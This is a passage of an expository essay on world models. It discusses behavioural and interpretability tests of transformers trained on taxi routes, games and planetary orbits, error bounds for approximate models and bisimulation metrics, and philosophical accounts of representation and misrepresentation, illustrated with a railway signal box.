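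The 1 per cent threshold is a weakness because changing it can change which continuations count as accepted. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid needing a threshold by playing chess against a network and choosing legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 networks they trained sometimes made illegal moves. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 97 per cent against one that chose moves to provoke errors. An illegal reply proves that a network does not follow the rules in every position, but failing to find one would not prove that it does.

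Even perfect scores on any of these tests would not show what mechanism produced them. A complete table of routes would pass the compression test, the distinction test and every detour test, just as the fourth box in the yard passes every test of its lamp.

### The same networks from inside

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi networks and found that the one trained on random walks contained a very accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations that the taxi was there at least nine times out of ten. When they injected the code for an intersection and gave the network a direction, the code that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets.

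The network also used this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the turn that led from there to the destination. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

Researchers traced the network's impossible directions to errors about position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the code for the current intersection becomes weak, and a wrong one can replace it. Such rides are rare in the training data, where rides typically start 9 turns from the destination, compared with 32 in the test. A driver with a perfect map would also give directions that fit no real street if she were wrong about where she was.

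The compression scores measured something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low score therefore came mostly from the difficulty of the remaining journey rather than a failure to encode that the two routes had met. Strengthening the code for the correct position raised the original score from 0.52 to 0.69.

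The two networks trained on shortest paths had much poorer maps. Only 13 and 17 per cent of their intersections passed the same decoding test, and a probe for streets found the correct next intersection in 24 and 12 per cent of cases. The conclusion that Vafa and colleagues drew from behaviour seems right for these networks. For the random-walk network, the failures are evidence against the coherence of the whole system on unfamiliar rides, but an outsider could not tell whether the fault was in the map or in how the network used it.

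### From orbits to forces

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network carries over to new tasks. They compare the network with Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton, whose laws explain the orbits and much else. Under Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

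where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. It was then trained a little further to output forces. Given 1 per cent of the true values for the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, a search for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all physically meaningless. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

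They also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave consistent labels to other move sequences that led to the same boards. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating sequences with the same board alike, and a transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71. When the networks confused different boards, the boards often allowed the same legal moves. Grouping move sequences by their legal next moves would be compact and would predict the next move well, but it would lose part of the board.

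Yet pre-training did help with other new tasks. The pre-trained transformer was 96 per cent accurate at judging which colour had more discs, against 75 per cent for the untrained one. Beckmann and colleagues also found that their random-walk network gave similar but distinguishable codes to intersections with the same legal turns. A network can therefore tend to group states by legal moves and still have a detailed map.

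Three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when Vafa and colleagues gave them a planet's path and a few of the forces. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. All three had almost certainly encountered Newton's law in their training text, so their failure shows only that they did not apply it here. The models are more than a year old, and the test covered only five solar systems.

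Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to how its coordinates were encoded. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training even neighbouring positions had unrelated codes. After training, the codes still gave only a rough map of space, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to the earlier positions, in a simplified setting with one planet.

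These networks represented different quantities depending on how much of the past they could use. When they received only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. When they received 100 positions, the probe recovered the shape with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Probes do not show that the networks used these quantities, but the contrast suggests that they predicted the same orbits in two different ways. The networks with the longer past also predicted more accurately, so ranking networks by accuracy would favour those that seem to fit ellipses over those that seem to compute forces.

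Whether the ellipse counts as a model of the planet depends on what one wants to predict. It predicts the planet's future positions well enough as long as nothing disturbs the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a grasp of the underlying law allows reliable predictions in truly new situations. Telling the two methods apart from their predictions alone would require a task in which ellipses fail, such as predicting the path of a planet pulled by two stars. No ellipse would fit that path, but a rule based on forces could be extended to this case by adding the second pull.

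## How a model can be approximate or wrong

Suppose the signal in the yard sticks for a step one time in a hundred instead of advancing, while the notched wheel still turns at every step. No homomorphism now connects the signal to the wheel, and no bisimulation pairs them, because the wheel never sticks. By the exact definitions, the wheel is no longer a model of the signal, although it still gives the right next phase 99 times in 100. Most people would call it a good model with a small error.

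Models can fall short of their targets in different ways, and a definition that handles one of them may fail on another:

- An approximate model gives nearly the right answers, as the wheel does for the sticking signal.
- A partial model covers only some aspects of its target, as the parity blinker does. Exact definitions handle this case well.
- A misrepresentation is about its target but wrong about it. If the railway changes the timetable so that the signal shows red for three phases and green for one, a wheel that still follows the old order misrepresents the signal.

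### How errors add up

To measure an approximation, one needs a distance between what the model predicts and what the target does. For chance processes, a common choice is total variation:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)|,

where the sum runs over all states *s*. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any event. From phase 0, the wheel gives phase 1 a probability of 1. The sticking signal moves to phase 1 with probability 0.99 and stays at 0 with probability 0.01, so the distance is 0.01.

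If every one-step prediction is off by at most 0.01, predictions about a run of 30 steps are off by at most 30 × 0.01 = 0.30. This is because, if the model and the target start in the same state and their random outcomes are matched as often as possible, they diverge at each step with a probability of at most 0.01. The chance that they diverge at some point in 30 steps is at most the sum of these probabilities. The exact limit is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26, because they can diverge for the first time only once. If a train blocks the camera for 30 steps, the chance that the signal sticks at least once and the wheel loses its place is also about 0.26.

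People who use a model to make decisions care more about how much its errors could cost them. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts by 0.95, so that a reward counts for 5 per cent less with each step of delay. The most it can earn is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose also that its model has the rewards exactly right and that each one-step prediction is off by at most 0.01. For any fixed policy, one can bound the error in the predicted total as follows:

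1. At one step, the model puts a probability of at most 0.01 on the wrong next states. At worst, this confuses a future worth 20 with one worth nothing, an error of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.
2. That future begins one step later, so the error counts for 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.
3. The same error can occur at every step. The discounted steps add up to 20, so the total error is at most 0.19 × 20 = 3.8.

If an agent uses a model to choose its policy, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the model's largest error in estimating a policy's value, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

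The bound depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks, even though the one-step error is the same in every row:

| Discount | Highest possible total | Largest error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99% |

These are worst cases, and the true error may be much smaller. But they show why no single cut-off can separate models from non-models. If wagons never block the view for more than two steps, the wheel is wrong at most about 2 per cent of the time, because the camera corrects it at each clear view. That may be good enough for a signaller deciding when to take a break, but not for one about to send a train through. Anyone who says the wheel is accurate enough to count as a model has to say for how many steps, and how serious an error would be.

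### Distances between states

Exact matching also keeps apart states that differ only slightly. The pump's two faults no longer merge if the chance of repair from fault C turns out to be 0.21 instead of 0.2, and the chance of staying at C 0.69 instead of 0.7. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, object that the probabilities in such models usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so a definition shouldn't depend on their exact values. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

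*d*(*s*, *s′*) = max over actions of ( *c*ᵣ × difference in reward + *c*ₜ × distance between next-state distributions ).

States at distance zero are bisimilar. The constants *c*ᵣ and *c*ₜ set how much rewards and transitions count, and a natural choice is to set *c*ₜ to the discount and *c*ᵣ to one minus the discount.

Ferns and colleagues compare next-state distributions using either a version of total variation or the Kantorovich distance. The Kantorovich distance considers all the ways of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, and takes the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved. The distance between two states therefore depends on the distances between their successors, but one can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle.

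The choice of distance matters a lot for the pump. Suppose the reward is 1 when the pump works and 0 when it is broken, with a discount of 0.95. The two faults lead to each other at very different rates, so the total variation distance between them is 0.38. The Kantorovich distance is only about 0.0012, because it counts moving probability between nearly equivalent states as a small change. Ferns and colleagues prove that either distance, divided by *c*ᵣ, is an upper bound on the difference between the best achievable totals from the two states. Here the bounds are 7.6 and 0.024, and the true difference is about 0.024. A manager who used total variation would keep the faults separate unnecessarily. In a test on a five-by-five grid, total variation went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything when the discount was high, though it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

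For systems whose states vary continuously, control theorists apply the tolerance to the outputs. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) uses a definition that Girard and Pappas published in 2007. An ε-approximate bisimulation pairs states whose outputs differ by at most ε, and whenever either system takes a step from a paired state, the other can take a step that keeps the states paired. Suppose a water tank's excess over room temperature halves at each step, and a digital model halves its own reading and rounds the result to a whole degree. An excess and a reading are paired if they differ by at most one degree. Halving reduces the difference to at most half a degree and rounding adds at most another half, so the next excess and reading are also paired. A model that starts within one degree therefore stays within one degree, even though each step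 may add a rounding error.

If the excess doubled at each step instead, any gap would double too and eventually exceed any fixed tolerance. Whether small errors fade or grow therefore depends on the target as well as the model. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) looks for models of this kind whose states can be listed, for control systems with a continuum of states. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) loosens the definition by also letting the matched inputs differ.

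### Being wrong about something

A distance measure is less helpful for the changed timetable. The signal now shows red, red, red and green, while the wheel still gives red, red, green and green. By any reasonable measure, the wheel is a poor model of this signal and a perfect model of the one in the other town, which still keeps the old timetable. But people in the yard would call the box an out-of-date model of their own signal, not an accurate model of a signal it has never been connected to.

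An error can also disappear if an observer is free to choose the map. Suppose the wheel is one notch ahead of the signal under the old timetable. If the observer pairs phase 0 with notch 1, phase 1 with notch 2 and so on, the diagram commutes exactly. The wheel is wrong only if something other than the map, such as the lamp colour each notch produces, already fixes which notch stands for which phase.

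Philosophers of science have debated the same problem for scientific models. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argued against theories on which one thing represents another just by being similar or isomorphic to it. One of his objections is that isomorphism has the wrong logical properties. If the wheel is isomorphic to the signal, then the signal is isomorphic to the wheel, but the signal does not represent the wheel. Isomorphism is also reflexive and transitive, whereas representation need not be. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez gives the example of an engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge. The drawing represents the bridge, and the bridge can serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but the drawing does not therefore represent Edinburgh.

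His other objection is that such theories can't account for misrepresentation. A wrong model lacks the required match, so on these theories it isn't a model of its target. He adds that people can mistake what a model is a model of. A structural match may even pick out the wrong target, as it does when the old timetable matches the signal in the other town.

A one-way map, such as a homomorphism, avoids the problem of symmetry, but every system still has a homomorphism to itself, and a map that fails to commute is still not a homomorphism. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, argue that each of several structural maps, including weakened ones, fails to cover at least one common kind of inaccurate model.

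### Partial structures, users and functions

Newton da Costa and Steven French reply by weakening the structures instead of the map between them. In a partial structure, each relation divides cases into those where it holds, those where it does not, and those where nobody yet knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* illustrates this with the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The balls' masses and velocities correspond to those of the atoms, their colours correspond to nothing, and it is not known whether some of their other properties correspond to anything. A partial isomorphism has to match only the cases where a relation is known to hold or known not to hold.

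This works for a model that leaves things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that it is less clear how it works for a model that distorts things, such as a model of the solar system in which the sun is a perfect sphere. The wheel in the yard gives green when the signal is red, rather than leaving the third colour open. Bueno and French reply that without some shared structure, a model's success would be a miracle. That is plausible, but it is an argument about what makes models useful, and a wrong model can be about its target without being useful.

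Bas van Fraassen argues that one thing represents another only if someone uses, makes or takes it to do so. A user picks out a target and claims that the model shares its structure. That claim can be false, so a model can be wrong. The user's choice of target also gives representation a direction, since the model represents the target and not the reverse. Isomorphism then becomes a standard for judging a model's accuracy rather than a condition for being a model.

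In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) defend a more detailed account of this kind. A model denotes its target and displays certain properties, a key translates these into properties that the target might have, and the model's users ascribe at least one of them to the target. One of their examples is the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that models an economy. A rule equates a litre of water with a certain sum of money, so users ascribe amounts of money, not water, to the economy. If the translated figures are wrong, the machine misrepresents the economy but is still a model of it. The key also allows deliberate distortions, since it can translate a simplified property into a more realistic one.

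Suárez himself requires only that a model direct informed users to its target and allow them to draw specific conclusions about it, which need not all be true. If we let a sheet of paper stand for the sea and two pens for ships, we can infer that the ships may collide. We could infer much less if the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships.

All these accounts work well for a chart on the signaller's wall, because the signaller can say what it represents. They are harder to apply to a model inside an agent, because such a model usually has no reader. Van Fraassen excludes representations that arise naturally, without a user. Other philosophers trace all representation back to the mental states of the people who use it, but we cannot assume those states when explaining what it is for a brain to contain a model.

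Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) uses a system's history, instead of a user, to determine what its internal states represent. For Shea, a state gets its content from its role in how the system performs its functions, and the system has those functions because evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilised what it does. If a state helped to produce good results because it matched some condition in the world, it represents that condition, and it is in error when the condition does not hold. Suppose the railway tried out many boxes and kept only those whose wheels stayed in step with this signal. The match with this signal explains why the present box is there, so when the timetable changes, the wheel misrepresents this signal rather than correctly representing another.

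This seems the best available answer for organisms, and it extends to machines that someone has selected or trained. Its drawback is that two identical boxes, like the two identical cups of coffee, can differ in what they represent. A wheel that formed by accident would not be wrong about anything, at least until it had done something useful.

### Beliefs about the wrong environment

Belief maps allow for error, as the counter that treated red and green as coin tosses showed. After two reds, a box with the seven belief states for the old timetable assigns probability 1 to green coming next. Under the new timetable, the camera may then report a third red, so the observer can say that the box's model is coherent but wrong.

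The belief maps in the theorem about good regulators can't be wrong in this way. They use the real environment as the attributed model, and the belief always includes the true state as long as the pair stays in the regulating set. To describe a regulator with false beliefs, an observer has to attribute a different environment to it or start the pair outside the set.

If the attributed environment is not the real one, something else must connect the beliefs to the real one. The sensors do this in part. The box's camera points at this signal, so only this signal, not the one in the other town, can contradict the box's predictions. But that connection does not settle which features of the signal the beliefs are about. The counter's eventual belief in a bias of one half could be a false belief that the colours are independent, a true belief about how often red appears, or a belief about a coin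 that does not exist. To choose between these readings, an observer needs a translation from the attributed states to the real ones. The consistency condition doesn't supply one, but a history of the kind that Shea describes might.

### Maps between imperfect models

Stuart Armstrong proposed a framework for comparing models without assuming that any of them is correct. In this framework, a generalised model consists of a set of features and a probability distribution *Q* over possible worlds, each of which is a combination of values for the features. One model of a gas might use pressure, volume and temperature as its features, as the ideal gas laws do, while another might use the positions and velocities of the atoms.

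A morphism between two such models is a relation *r* that pairs worlds in one with worlds in the other. For every set of worlds *E*₀ in the first model and *E*₁ in the second, it must satisfy

*Q*₀(*E*₀) ≤ *Q*₁(*r*(*E*₀)) and *Q*₁(*E*₁) ≤ *Q*₀(*r*⁻¹(*E*₁)),

where *r*(*E*₀) is the set of all worlds that *r* pairs with some world in *E*₀, and *r*⁻¹ does the same in the other direction. This means that no probability disappears or comes from nowhere when one passes between the models.

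In a very simple case, the model of the whole gas makes it "hot" with probability 0.6 and "cold" with 0.4. The model of the atoms makes them slow with probability 0.3, medium with 0.3 and fast with 0.4. Slow atoms go with a cold gas, fast atoms with a hot one, and medium atoms with either. This relation is a morphism. One can picture probability flowing along the pairs:

| | Cold | Hot |
|---|---|---|
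| Slow | 0.3 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fast | 0 | 0.4 |

The columns add up to the first model's probabilities and the rows to the second's. Armstrong proves that every morphism between models with finitely many features has at least one such table, and often several, and that each table is itself a generalised model with the features of both. If the first model had given "cold" a probability of only 0.2, the relation would have failed, because slow atoms alone have a probability of 0.3 and can be paired only with a cold gas.

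Neither condition involves a real gas. The ideal gas laws ignore the forces between molecules, and a model of atoms as bouncing balls is false in many details, but a morphism can still connect the two. The morphism is useful for working out what is preserved when an agent replaces one imperfect model with another. It does not show how close either model is to the truth, or which gas the models are about.

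### Modelling a whole from inside

An agent with finitely many states that tries to model everything, including itself, must leave something out. If the agent has *m* possible states and the rest of the world has *n*, the two together have *m* × *n*, provided that every combination can occur. An isomorphism would need a different state of the agent for each combination, but the agent has only *m*, which is too few whenever *n* is at least two. For example, the four-notch wheel and the four-phase signal together have sixteen states. A wheel with sixteen notches would not solve the problem, because the pair would then have sixty-four.

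The argument counts all the states the whole could be in. Once the wheel is in step with the signal, only four of the sixteen combinations ever occur, and the wheel is isomorphic to the whole pair restricted to those four. But the wheel cannot represent being out of step. The argument also fails for infinite systems, since an infinite part can have as many states as the whole, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Even where the argument holds, and a small device cannot have a separate state for each state of a much larger system, the device may still hold a short rule that applies to all of them.

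A finite agent can therefore model the whole only coarsely, by treating many states as one, or partially, by leaving some things out. This is not always a loss. Pero and Suárez mention Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the land it shows, which is perfectly accurate but useless. The box in the yard can leave itself out of its model, because the signal changes in the same way whatever the wheel does. A robot that works the levers has to include at least a rough description of itself in any model that predicts the position of the points, because that position depends on which lever it pulls next.
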